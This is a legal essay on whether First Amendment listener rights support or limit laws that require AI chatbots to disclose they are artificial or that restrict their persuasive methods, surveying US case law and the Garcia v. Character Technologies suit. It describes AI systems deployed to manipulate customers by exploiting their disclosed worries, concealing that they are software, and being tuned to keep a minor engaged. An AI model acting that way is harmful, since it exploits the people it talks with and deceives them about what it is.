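# Listener rights as grounds for limiting persuasive AI systems

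## The question and the free speech law it rests on

Listener rights are claims that people hold as receivers of speech rather than as speakers. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and judges who apply it have usually looked at what the government did to a speaker. A smaller body of law concerns the audience. It matters more now that legislatures want AI systems to identify themselves as artificial and, in some cases, want to restrict how those systems persuade people. These laws are meant to help listeners, so whether they survive in court depends largely on how much weight judges give to listeners' interests.

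Suppose a man is buying a used car online. A chat window opens, signed "Megan". Megan is a language model (software that generates text) that the dealer has set up to sell extended warranties. Over twenty minutes, the man mentions a new baby and a breakdown last winter. The model's replies repeatedly mention both, along with a discount that ends at midnight. He buys a $2,900 warranty. The discount does end at midnight, and every statement about the warranty is true. Nothing in the chat discloses that Megan is software, and the man never asks.

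His state might respond by passing a law that requires the dealer to tell customers, at the start, that they are dealing with an AI. Or it might forbid the method, for instance by barring sales software from pressing a sale by using worries that customers reveal. Who could raise a constitutional objection to either law?

Dobson Santiago (2026) assumes in *The Listener's First Amendment* that a language model has no free speech claim of its own. He cites a federal appeals court that refused to hear such a claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat, because a cat is not a "person" under the Bill of Rights. The dealer, unlike the model, could bring a claim. When the government compels a company to publish information about its products, it regulates the company's speech, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, and the company can ask a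 court to strike the law down. The dealer would argue that the ban on methods censors a sales pitch.

The customer loses nothing when the dealer has to tell him a fact. But the ban on methods deprives him of words he might have wanted to read (a new father may be glad of a reminder that cars break down), so he could plausibly challenge it. A company may be able to make that argument for him. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge let a chatbot company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's output, although she was not yet prepared to hold that the output was speech. A customer who later regrets buying the warranty has no First Amendment claim against the dealer.

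### What the First Amendment reaches

The First Amendment binds federal, state and local governments but not private companies, a rule lawyers call the state action doctrine. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a private nonprofit that ran Manhattan's public access television channels suspended two producers from its services after they made a film critical of it. The producers sued, claiming the nonprofit had violated their free speech rights. The Supreme Court ruled against them, five to four, because the nonprofit was not the government. A private body can count as the government in a few narrow circumstances, such as when it exercises a power that has traditionally belonged to the state alone, but the Court held that providing a forum for speech is not such a power. It added that state law could still bind the nonprofit.

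The dealer's silence about Megan may violate a state consumer protection statute, if one applies, but it cannot violate the First Amendment, which restricts only the government. The First Amendment becomes relevant only if the state acts against the dealer, and the dealer would then invoke it as a defense.

Much speech falls outside the First Amendment even when the government is the one restricting it. Tushnet (2017), in *The Coverage/Protection Distinction in the Law of Freedom of Speech*, separates coverage, meaning which activities' regulation courts evaluate under the First Amendment, from protection, meaning the conditions under which a regulation violates it. Courts decide coverage first, and that often settles the case. Shanor (2018), in *First Amendment Coverage*, gives contracts, commercial fraud and perjury as examples of what people would ordinarily call speech but courts do not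 traditionally examine as speech. Schauer (2004), in *The Boundaries of the First Amendment*, adds antitrust law, securities regulation and most of the law of evidence. Courts apply these laws without considering whether they are justified under the First Amendment.

Whether the First Amendment covers chatbot output is unsettled, as the judge's reluctance in *Garcia* suggests. If it doesn't, a state may regulate Megan much as it regulates car brakes. Even if the output is covered, the state may still win, because, as Dobson Santiago points out, coverage does not make speech immune from regulation.

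For covered speech, a court next looks at whether the law depends on the speech's content. A ban on outdoor fires is content-neutral even when it stops a protester from burning a flag, because it applies regardless of what the fire is meant to express. A ban on discussing abortion is content-based, and a ban on arguing for one side is viewpoint-based, which courts treat as worse still. Compelled disclosures are generally content-based too, because they dictate words that the speaker would otherwise leave out. A rule against playing on customers' worries is probably content-based as well, because an official would have to read the messages to know whether the dealer had broken it. An official could enforce a cap on messages per hour without reading them.

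These classifications determine which test the law must pass. The tests are called levels of scrutiny and can be roughly ranked by strictness. The Supreme Court set out the strictest, middle and most lenient levels in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), a case about age checks on pornographic websites. Special tests for disclosure and for commercial speech make up the rest.

- Strict scrutiny, the usual test for content-based laws, requires the state to use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest, and few laws survive it.
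- Exacting scrutiny, which applies to election and donor disclosure, requires a substantial relation to an important interest and, since 2021, narrow tailoring in donor cases.
- Intermediate scrutiny, the test for content-neutral laws, requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and a law that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.
- The *Central Hudson* test, a version of intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech (speech that proposes a transaction or is closely tied to one), requires a law to advance a substantial interest directly and to go no further than necessary.
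- The *Zauderer* test lets the state compel commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.
- Rational-basis review, which applies to unprotected speech such as fraud, upholds a law if any conceivable set of facts would make it reasonable.

The sales agent, Megan, is about as easy a case as the state will get. Megan's pitch proposes a sale, so it is very likely commercial speech, and the state could defend both of its laws under intermediate scrutiny or a more lenient standard. The state would lose that advantage if the same software promoted a ballot measure.

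A state might also try to avoid the usual tiers of scrutiny by describing its rule as one about conduct or product design. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that courts apply a less uniform standard to laws that mainly regulate conduct and burden speech only incidentally, and that this standard is sometimes close to rational-basis review. But the Court limited this approach in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to practise "conversion therapy" on minors, and defended the law as a regulation of treatment. Eight justices held that, as applied to a counsellor who only talked with her clients, the law regulated speech by viewpoint, whatever the state called it. Nearly everything Megan does is also talk, so a legislature that calls her sentences a "design feature" should expect the dealer to challenge that label under *Chiles*.

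### Speakers and listeners

The tests reflect different ideas of what free speech is for. A speaker-centred theory holds that free speech exists chiefly to protect the speaker. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* describes it, people shape their own lives partly by declaring what they think, so even a private diary plausibly deserves protection. A listener-centred theory starts with the audience, because a state that bans a book for its arguments treats citizens as children who cannot make up their own minds. The encyclopedia's example is a ban on Marx's *Capital*. Marx is dead and probably not much wronged by the ban, so the serious complaint belongs to the living adults who might have read him.

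Much as with Marx, nobody has to decide whether a language model has anything at stake. In *Robotic Speakers and Human Listeners*, Norton (2018) argues that most theories of free speech don't require that decision, because they value speech for informing people, helping them govern themselves and improving their choices, and a machine's words can do all of that. She concludes that machine speech is hard to exclude from First Amendment coverage.

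A speaker-centred theory gives the state little support in the used car case. The state can point out that Megan has no self to express, but the dealer still has a message and does not want to interrupt it. Correcting the customer's ignorance is then just another policy goal to weigh against the dealer's wish. A listener-centred theory gives that ignorance constitutional weight, because free speech is supposed to serve, in part, the customer's ability to judge what he hears. But the same theory also helps the dealer. If the state insults people by deciding which arguments they may hear, then banning an effective sales pitch seems to insult them in the same way.

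Judges now mostly talk about speakers. In *Chiles* the Court described an "inalienable right of every individual to decide for himself" how to speak. The Southern California Law Review's *Editor's Note* (2025), introducing a symposium on listener interests, criticises federal courts for increasingly turning away from older cases that explicitly recognised listeners. But the shift may be smaller than the courts' wording suggests. The symposium article *Pluralism and Listeners' Choices Online* cites scholarship finding that many rules phrased in terms of speakers were designed with listeners in mind.

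### Three claims about listeners

The phrase "listeners' rights" covers three claims that do quite different work.

Strictly, a listener right is a claim by the person who receives speech that the state may not block it. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld such a claim for Americans whose foreign political mail the Post Office was holding back. The claim can succeed even when the speaker has no rights, which makes it useful to AI companies. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein as saying that if listeners want to hear something, the state must justify restricting it, even when the source "lacks constitutional rights". *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) likewise concludes that the Constitution probably protects AI output through the people who receive it. But a listener right applies only against the government,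 so nobody can use it to make a private speaker say anything.

A listener interest is what a person stands to gain or lose from speech, when the state gives that as its reason for regulating the speaker. American law accepts such reasons in some areas. Norton points to advertising, where the consumer's interest in truthful information explains both why the First Amendment protects advertisements and why the state may prohibit misleading ones. Governments also sometimes require doctors and lawyers to disclose information to the people who rely on them. Norton would extend the idea to machines and let the government require truthful disclosure that a message comes from one. She argues that people use the source of a message to judge how far to trust it.

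A private speaker may also owe a duty to its listeners, such as a dealer's duty to be candid with customers. These duties come from contract law, tort law and statutes, not from the Constitution. Bhagwat (2025), in *Respecting Listeners' Autonomy*, writes of listeners' "interests" rather than rights against private speakers, because under the state action doctrine listeners have First Amendment rights only against the state.

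The state's power to regulate AI persuasion depends on the listener interest. A listener right only limits what the government can do, so a duty on the dealer has to come from a legislature or a court. If a legislature imposes one, the dealer will raise the First Amendment, and the state will have to justify the law under whichever test applies. Its justification is the harm to the customer, who did not know that he was dealing with software or could not detect the methods used on him. A court has to accept that this harm is serious, and the law has to reduce it. Whether the law does so is partly a question of evidence, because a notice does not protect customers who scroll past it.

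On Bhagwat's account, the argument is likely to be easier to make against an undisclosed AI than against Megan's methods. He observes that when a listener wants information a speaker would rather not give, the speaker generally wins in politics and culture, but disclosure duties are everywhere in commerce. McDonald's, for example, has to tell customers how many calories are in a Big Mac, though it presumably does not want to. An undisclosed AI in a sales chat fits that commercial pattern well. Megan's methods fit Bhagwat's categories much less neatly. He would let the state penalise a speaker who keeps addressing an individual who has asked to be left alone, but the car buyer never asked Megan to stop, and Bhagwat would not let officials decide on listeners' behalf that certain content is unwelcome.

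### Persuasive systems, disclosure duties and limits

A persuasive AI system composes messages for people and is built or deployed to change what they believe, feel or do. The aim may be a sale, a vote, a donation or just a longer conversation. This aim belongs to the company or campaign behind the system, so the definition does not depend on whether software can have intentions. Megan fits the definition, as does a campaign chatbot that argues with undecided voters. A companion chatbot (an AI system that sustains a human-like relationship with a user over repeated conversations) also fits if its maker has tuned it to keep people talking. A chatbot that only answers questions about tax deadlines does not. Simple bots that push a hashtag up the rankings, like those that spread propaganda during the 2016 American election, are a borderline case because they compose very little, though a law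 about "bots" may well cover them.

A disclosure duty adds a fact to the dealer's pitch and leaves the rest alone. That fact may hurt the pitch by changing how the customer reads every later line, which is largely its purpose. But the customer still decides what to make of it. For that reason Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, who favour broad protection for AI output, allow that giving listeners more information "may fit well" with a protection that exists for listeners' sake.

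A limit on persuasion bans a method even when the customer knows exactly what he is dealing with and wants to continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the legal scholar David Strauss's principle that the government may not suppress speech on the ground that it is likely to persuade people to do something the government thinks harmful. A state that bans Megan's approach because it sells too many warranties violates that principle. The state could better argue that the approach is manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, as distinct from lying and coercion. It would then have to explain to a judge when a friendly remark about a new baby becomes manipulation.

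## How the Supreme Court came to protect listeners

The First Amendment mentions speech and the press but not audiences. The Supreme Court worked out how far it protects audiences in cases decided between 1943 and 1978, eight of which matter most. In most of the eight, the government was keeping something from people who wanted it. In only one, the Court let the government make a speaker carry words it didn't want to carry, for the audience's sake. A state also compels speech for the audience's sake when it orders a company's chatbot to identify itself.

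### Leaflets and foreign mail

Struthers, Ohio, was a steel town where many people worked nights and slept during the day. The city made it a crime to knock or ring a doorbell in order to hand someone a leaflet, and the mayor's court fined a Jehovah's Witness ten dollars for delivering an invitation to a religious meeting. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court threw out her conviction in *Martin v. City of Struthers* (1943). Justice Hugo Black wrote that the freedom to distribute literature "necessarily protects the right to receive it".

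The city had decent reasons. Night workers needed their sleep, burglars sometimes posed as canvassers, and the householder whose leaflet led to the arrest was more irritated than pleased to get it. Black objected that the city had decided for every household, including those that would have welcomed the visit. A city could instead punish people who call at a home after the occupant has told them to stay away, which would leave the choice to each household. Black also accepted that a city could require some form of identification to stop criminals from posing as canvassers. The Court later limited that power in *Watchtower v. Village of Stratton* (2002), when it struck down a village's rule that religious canvassers had to register for a permit before going door to door.

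The Witness had a speech claim of her own, which the right to receive only strengthened, but the plaintiffs in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) had to rely on that right alone. A 1962 statute required the Post Office to hold unsealed mail from certain foreign countries if it was "communist political propaganda". The statute borrowed an older definition of propaganda, which depended partly on whether the material was meant to "prevail upon, indoctrinate, convert, induce, or in any other way influence" Americans on certain political subjects. The Post Office sent each addressee a card. Anyone who didn't return it within 20 days lost the item, and the Post Office assumed that they wanted nothing similar in future.

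Corliss Lamont, a pamphlet publisher, sued after the Post Office held his copy of the *Peking Review*. The Post Office replied that it would treat the lawsuit as a request for communist propaganda and stop holding his mail. The Court took the case anyway and struck the statute down. It held only that the government may not make people ask in writing for their own mail. Justice William O. Douglas thought the request card would deter people, especially schoolteachers without tenure and anyone who needed a security clearance. The Court did not decide whether officials could use the definition of propaganda for other purposes.

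Justice William Brennan's concurrence has had more influence on later arguments about listeners. The senders were foreign governments or people working for them, and it was doubtful that they had any First Amendment rights. Brennan thought this didn't matter, because the addressees were asserting their own. The Constitution doesn't expressly guarantee access to publications, but he reasoned that the right to express ideas would achieve little if willing readers could not receive them. Without the freedom to receive ideas, he wrote, there would be a "barren marketplace of ideas" with sellers but no buyers. He also rejected the government's defence that a reply card was a mere inconvenience. People who disliked foreign propaganda could already ask the Post Office to stop delivering it, so the statute's burden fell on people who might want to read it.

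According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, *Lamont v. Postmaster General* was the Supreme Court's first decision to hold that the First Amendment includes a right to receive information, and its first to strike down a federal law under the speech and press clauses.

### Films at home

Four years later, the Court applied the right to material that nobody had a right to sell. Federal and state agents searched a Georgia man's house for evidence of illegal bookmaking and found three reels of film in a desk drawer. They watched the films there, decided they were obscene and arrested him. Georgia convicted him of possessing obscene matter.

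In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court reversed a man's conviction for possessing obscene films at home, even though it assumed the films were obscene. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that people have a constitutional right to receive information and ideas "regardless of their social worth". Georgia argued that if a state may protect a citizen's body, it may also protect his mind. Marshall answered that a state may not control a person's private thoughts, however noble its purpose. Georgia also argued that obscene films lead to sexual crimes. Marshall found little evidence for this and compared Georgia's position to banning the possession of chemistry books because readers might use them to make liquor at home.

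Marshall based the right to receive the films largely on the privacy of the home, where they were kept, and left laws against distributing obscenity in place. In *United States v. Reidel* (1971), a distributor argued that if adults may possess obscene material, someone must be free to deliver it to them, and the Court rejected the argument. Obscenity is an unusual category, so *Reidel* doesn't settle how the Court would treat ordinary speech, but it does show that a listener's right need not extend to the supplier.

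### A radio station's duty to its audience

In November 1964, a Pennsylvania radio station broadcast a fifteen-minute talk by the Reverend Billy James Hargis. He attacked Fred Cook, who had written a book criticizing the Republican politician Barry Goldwater. Hargis said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges and that Cook had then worked for a communist-affiliated publication. Cook asked for free airtime to reply, and the station refused.

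The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, ordered the station to provide it. The FCC based the order on its fairness doctrine, a policy that required stations to cover public issues and give each side fair treatment. The station argued that the First Amendment let it broadcast what it liked and exclude whom it liked.

The Court upheld the order without dissent in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). Justice Byron White wrote that the right of "the viewers and listeners", not that of the broadcasters, was "paramount". He reasoned that the government has to decide who may broadcast, because two stations on one frequency drown each other out. If 100 people want licences and there are only ten frequencies, the ten who get licences have no better constitutional claim than the other 90. The government may therefore require a licensee to share its frequency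 and to act as a proxy for the community.

What White called a right worked as a listener interest. No listener had sued. Cook wanted to speak, and the FCC cited the public's interest in hearing both sides as its reason for regulating the station. That interest also justified only a modest rule, which required the station to add a reply to what it had already broadcast. White noted that the FCC had not stopped the station from airing a programme or its own opinions, and that doing either would have raised more serious questions.

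The broadcasters warned that stations would avoid controversy so as not to owe anyone airtime. White thought this speculative, but said the Court could reconsider if the fairness doctrine turned out to reduce the amount and quality of coverage. The FCC later concluded that the doctrine did have this effect, and stopped enforcing it in 1987.

### Unwilling and captive listeners

A listener may also want less speech. In 1967, Congress passed a law that let people who received advertisements they considered sexually provocative ask the Post Office to order the sender to stop all future mailings and take their household off its lists. Publishers and mail-order businesses sued, but the Court upheld the law in *Rowan v. Post Office Dept* (1970). According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the Court conceded that the law impeded the flow of ideas. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a mailer's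 right to communicate stops at the mailbox of someone who doesn't want the mail.

The law survived largely because no official judged the advertisements. Congress had left that judgment to the addressee's "sole discretion", and Burger accepted that a householder could use the law against a dry goods catalogue. *Rowan* is therefore consistent with *Martin*, since a city may not refuse leaflets on everyone's behalf, but each resident may refuse them and the government may enforce that refusal.

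The captive audience doctrine goes further by allowing some limits on speech that people cannot practically avoid, and these limits can apply before anyone has refused to listen. In *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988), the Court upheld a Wisconsin town's ban on picketing aimed at a particular home, adopted after protesters gathered outside a doctor's house. The Court reasoned that a person at home has nowhere to retreat to. In *Lehman v. City of Shaker Heights* (1974), the Court let a city refuse political advertisements on its buses. Justice Douglas cast the deciding vote, reasoning that commuters could not realistically avoid the messages.

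Outside the home, the Court usually expects people to look away. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), it reversed the conviction of a man who had walked through a courthouse corridor in a jacket with a vulgar slogan about the draft, since anyone offended could avert their eyes. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), protesters had stood with hateful signs about 1,000 feet from a Marine's funeral. The Court declined to treat the mourners as a captive audience and remarked that it had applied that doctrine only sparingly.

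The doctrine would probably do little for the man buying a used car, because he can close the chat window at any time. A state would have a better argument against a system that keeps phoning people at home after they have asked it to stop.

### The professors who wanted to hear Mandel

Ernest Mandel was a Belgian journalist and Marxist economist. In 1969, students at Stanford invited him to a conference on technology and the third world, and several other universities also invited him to speak. Federal law barred people who advocated the doctrines of world communism from entering the country unless the attorney general granted a waiver. Mandel had received waivers in 1962 and 1968, apparently without knowing it. This time the government refused, saying he had strayed from the stated purposes of his 1968 trip. He gave one of his talks by transatlantic telephone.

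In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), Mandel's lawyers conceded that he had no constitutional right to enter the country. The case therefore depended on the American professors who had joined his suit because they wanted to hear and debate him. The government argued that they could read his books or call him. Justice Harry Blackmun answered for the Court that sustained discussion in person may have qualities that a tape or a telephone call lacks, and he was reluctant to hold that other means of access eliminated the professors' interest.

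The professors still lost. Congress has nearly complete power over the admission of foreigners. Blackmun also thought that because almost every excluded speaker has somebody who would like to meet him, accepting the professors' argument would force judges either to let everyone in or to weigh the size of each audience and the merit of each speaker's ideas. The Court held that if the government gives a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason for refusing a waiver, judges will not weigh that reason against the interests of people who want to hear the speaker.

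Marshall, dissenting, called the freedoms to speak and to hear "two sides of the same coin" and would have required a compelling reason for the exclusion. Douglas dissented as well. He called the alleged abuses of the 1968 visit trivial, since they seemed to consist mainly of speaking at more universities than Mandel had listed. (The majority pointed out that the government had also complained about his appearance at an event that raised money for French students.)

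*Mandel* is an awkward precedent for both sides. It confirms that listeners can have a First Amendment interest when the speaker has no claim, but it also shows that this interest may carry little weight when the government has strong powers over the subject. The immigration setting explains much of the result, so the case is a weaker guide to how listeners would fare against an ordinary state law.

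### Drug prices and corporate campaign money

Virginia treated it as unprofessional conduct for a pharmacist to advertise prescription drug prices. In one part of the state, the same quantity of the antibiotic tetracycline cost anywhere from $1.20 to $9.00. Consumers challenged the rule in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council, Inc.* (1976), and no pharmacist joined them as a plaintiff. Justice Blackmun wrote for the Court that when a speaker is willing, the First Amendment protects a message's recipients as well as its source. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, this was the first explicit ruling that purely commercial speech deserves protection.

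The state said it was protecting the same consumers. If pharmacists competed on price, they might cut corners, and customers might chase discounts and lose the attention of a pharmacist who knew their medical history. Blackmun didn't dismiss the worry, but he would not let the state address it by keeping people ignorant. He thought it better to assume that people can see their own interests once they are well enough informed. Justice William Rehnquist, the only dissenter, pointed out that a consumer group could collect and publish the prices itself. The majority replied that the government cannot suppress a message merely because its audience could get it another way.

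The decision gives sellers a strong argument against limits on truthful advertising, and the Court relied on similar reasoning when it struck down a Vermont restriction on drug marketing in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). But Blackmun reasoned from the value of information to buyers, so he also left room for rules that make advertising more informative. He wrote that the First Amendment lets a state ensure that commercial information flows "cleanly as well as freely". The state could still prohibit false and misleading advertisements, and it could require warnings or extra facts where an advertisement would otherwise deceive.

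Two years later, the Court extended the argument from shoppers to voters. Massachusetts barred companies from spending money to influence a referendum unless the question materially affected their business, and declared that questions about personal income tax never did. The First National Bank of Boston and several other companies wanted to campaign against a proposed graduated income tax. The state's highest court upheld the law after asking what First Amendment rights a corporation has.

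In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed the state court's decision five to four. Justice Lewis Powell thought the state court should have asked whether the law restricted speech that the First Amendment was meant to protect. He reasoned that speech about a referendum informs voters just as well when it comes from a bank. The companies thus won partly because of their audience's interests, and AI companies can make the same argument.

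Massachusetts had also argued that corporate money would drown out other voices. Powell found no evidence that it had. He added that even if advertising did sway the vote, speech's power to persuade people is "hardly a reason to suppress it". That reasoning is a serious obstacle for any state that wants to restrict an AI system simply because it persuades well. But in a footnote, Powell accepted that the state could require advertisements to identify their source so that people could evaluate the arguments.

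White, who had written *Red Lion*, dissented. He agreed that the public has an interest in hearing from companies. But he argued that corporate speech of this kind did not express any individual's beliefs, and that the state could reasonably stop companies from dominating a political debate with wealth the law had helped them accumulate.

### Sorting the cases by direction

People who say the Supreme Court protects listeners may be thinking of quite different cases. The table sorts the eight cases by what the listeners' claims or interests were supposed to achieve.

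| Direction | Cases | Who relied on the listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners against a regulation | *Martin*, *Lamont*, *Stanley*, *Virginia Pharmacy* and *Bellotti*, which the challengers won; *Mandel*, which they lost | A leafleteer, readers, a film owner, consumers, banks and professors |
| Listeners' interests in support of a regulation | *Red Lion* | The FCC |
| An unwilling listener refusing speech | *Rowan* | The Post Office, enforcing householders' requests |

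A state defending a bot disclosure law needs cases like those in the middle row, which lists only one, about radio. A few later decisions also belong there. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Court upheld a law that labelled certain foreign films "political propaganda" and required disclosures about who was behind them. The law used essentially the same definition of propaganda as the statute in *Lamont*, but it did not keep the films from viewers, and the Court described the disclosures as helping the public evaluate them. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), the Court upheld, five to four, a requirement that cable companies carry local television stations, partly because it preserved the public's access to a variety of sources. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), better known for freeing corporate election spending, upheld disclosure rules because they help voters judge what they hear.

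In these later cases, the government added information or another speaker. The clearest example of the Court allowing a limit on persuasion itself is a commercial case, *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978). An Ohio lawyer had visited an eighteen-year-old car accident victim in hospital and pressed her to hire him. The Court let the state discipline him, because a trained advocate who asks for an answer on the spot gives a vulnerable person little chance to reflect or compare options. But the case involved a face-to-face meeting and a profession that states have long regulated, so a company selling car warranties through a chatbot could reasonably argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it.

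The imbalance between the rows is among constitutional cases, not among laws in general. Legislatures pass plenty of rules for listeners' benefit, and many never produce a Supreme Court case because nobody thinks they are unconstitutional. Even so, a state that quotes *Red Lion* on the "paramount" right of listeners is relying on an outlier among these cases.

### Why *Red Lion* did not spread

White's argument depended on the shortage of frequencies. He expressly did not address the broader claim that Congress may increase the number of views the public hears even where there is no shortage. The Court has since declined several opportunities to adopt a similar claim.

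*Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) concerned a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply to newspapers that attacked them. For readers, it served much the same purpose as the FCC's rule. A teachers' union leader running for the state legislature demanded space to answer two critical editorials, and the paper refused. The Court unanimously struck down the law, without discussing *Red Lion*. It reasoned that printing replies takes money and space, so editors might avoid criticising candidates, and that the choice of what to print belongs to editors. The Court acknowledged that a few owners controlled much of the press, but didn't think this entitled the government to tell them what to publish.

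The scarcity argument was even weaker for the internet. *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) concerned a federal law against sending indecent material to minors online. The government relied on broadcasting cases, and the Court answered that almost anyone could publish on the internet, so there was no shortage for the government to manage. The Court also weighed listeners' interests against the law, which suppressed a large amount of speech that adults have a right to receive. As *The Listener's First Amendment* observes, a listener's right that depends on scarce spectrum does not extend to a chatbot. More recently, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court rejected Texas's argument that it could regulate large social media platforms to correct the balance of views on them.

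Even in broadcasting, listeners could not enforce their "paramount" right themselves. The Democratic National Committee and a group of business executives opposed to the Vietnam War wanted to buy airtime for political messages, and broadcasters refused under a general policy against such advertisements. In *CBS v. Democratic National Committee* (1973), the Court held that neither the First Amendment nor federal communications law obliged stations to accept them. Congress had left editorial choices to the broadcasters, under the FCC's supervision. Brennan and Marshall dissented, partly because the policy kept the public from hearing opponents of the war in their own words. The decision makes it hard to read *Red Lion* as giving listeners a claim against a private speaker. *Red Lion* let the FCC regulate for listeners' benefit if it chose to.

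### Who can sue as a listener

A listener who objects to government censorship must also show a personal injury before a federal court will hear the case, a requirement called standing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users challenged federal officials' efforts to persuade platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. They argued, among other things, that the removals had deprived them of other people's speech.

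Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, called this theory "startlingly broad", since it would let every social media user sue over the censorship of anyone they said they wanted to hear. She wrote that a listener needs a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker", and gave the example of the professors in *Mandel*, who had invited him. None of the plaintiffs in *Murthy* had shown such a connection. It's not obvious how strictly lower courts should apply this requirement, since the consumers in *Virginia Pharmacy* wanted price information from pharmacists in general. Someone who talks to a particular chatbot every day would presumably find it easier to show a connection than someone who merely thinks that chatbots should be free to discuss anything.

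### The European Convention's right to receive

American judges had to infer a right to receive speech, but Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights states one, the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas without interference by public authority". The European Court of Human Rights held in *Leander v. Sweden* (1987) that this basically stops a government from blocking information that others are willing to share, which is close to the American listener right. But the European court has also applied Article 10 to disputes between private parties. In *Khurshid Mustafa and Tarzibachi v. Sweden* (2008), a landlord had evicted an immigrant family who refused to take down the satellite dish that brought them television in Arabic and Farsi. The court held that Sweden had violated the family's right to receive information because a Swedish court had upheld the eviction.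 The article's second paragraph also permits restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society" for certain listed purposes, such as protecting health or the rights of others. A European government can therefore defend a disclosure rule by arguing that it benefits the people who receive the message, and judges will ask whether the burden on the speaker is proportionate to that benefit.

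## Whether listeners' rights shield what a chatbot says

American AI companies have begun to defend themselves by invoking their users' right to receive speech. This defense doesn't depend on whether a language model has rights of its own. A chatbot company used it in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide. In May 2025 the judge accepted part of the argument, and the case settled before any appeals court reviewed her decision.

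### From foreign mail to chatbots

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson first consider whether a chatbot's output could be its maker's speech. The maker chooses which texts to train the model on and which answers to reward, much as a publisher hires reporters and sets rules for them. But the model also produces text that nobody at the company predicted or will ever read. Volokh and his co-authors find the question hard and think courts may not need to answer it, because users have rights of their own.

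Their argument about users starts from Supreme Court decisions that protected foreign propaganda, advertising and corporate speech largely for the sake of the people who receive them. Readers won in *Lamont* even though the senders may have had no rights, and consumers won in *Virginia Pharmacy* even though no pharmacist sued. Readers of dead authors such as Marx must likewise be protected in their own right, since courts have held that the dead have no constitutional rights.

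Volokh, Lemley and Henderson next argue, much as Norton does, that a machine's words can serve the purposes of free speech. They reason that people can learn at least as much from a chatbot as from a drug advertisement or the *Peking Review*. A law that restricts what chatbots may write about abortion or climate change would therefore deprive people of arguments they might have found persuasive, and they think the state should have to justify it as it would a law about human writing. They would apply the weaker protection for commercial speech only to output that is advertising.

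A state might reply that users have a right only to the output that remains after it regulates the company. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, answers with *Smith v. California* (1959). A Los Angeles ordinance had made booksellers criminally liable for stocking obscene books, even if they didn't know the contents. The Supreme Court struck it down, reasoning that a cautious bookseller would stock only books he had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books. Barthold argues that pressure on an AI company has the same effect on its users.

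*Smith* answers that reply well, but it doesn't settle whether listeners' rights protect text without a human author. Human beings wrote the books in *Smith*, the magazines in *Lamont* and the price lists in *Virginia Pharmacy*, so the Court had no reason to consider that question. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls the listener argument perhaps the most compelling one for protecting AI output, but rejects it because the output lacks a human author. It argues that output nobody intended as communication does not become speech when someone reads it, just as the crash of a falling tree does not become speech when someone hears it.

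A tree is a poor comparison for a chatbot, because people can learn subjects such as tax law from a chatbot. Dobson Santiago suggests in *The Listener's First Amendment* that courts should ask whether what reached the user carried meaning, which a chatbot's answer plainly does. That seems a sensible test for a right that belongs to listeners, but no Supreme Court decision requires it.

### The order in *Garcia*

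Sewell Setzer III was fourteen when he died in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, mostly ones that played characters from *Game of Thrones*, and his mother, Megan Garcia, believes they caused his death. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a Senate subcommittee that the company had designed its chatbots to seem human and to keep children engaged, and she asked Congress to make clear that the First Amendment is no defence for exploiting children. She attached the judge's order from her lawsuit to the testimony.

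The Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case, that a private lawsuit can raise a First Amendment question because a court uses the state's power when it orders someone to pay damages for their words. Character Technologies asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss all the claims, arguing that its users had a right to receive what its chatbots wrote.

It was odd for Character AI to rely on its users' right to receive speech when it could have claimed its own right to publish. Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the company may have done so to avoid saying whether it is the publisher of its chatbots' words, which would let it deny being one if somebody sued it for defamation. He thinks the ruling was badly wrong, but believes the company gave up some of its best arguments by relying on its users' rights. He is also uncomfortable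 with praising a listener's right to receive speech that the listener was allegedly addicted to.

Conway first had to decide whether the company could assert its users' rights. Courts normally let people assert only their own. They make an exception, known as third-party standing, for a litigant who has a close relationship with the people whose rights are at stake, if something hinders those people from protecting themselves. Courts apply this exception generously to sellers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court let a beer vendor assert young men's rights in challenging an Oklahoma law that let her sell weak beer to women at 18 but not to men under 21.

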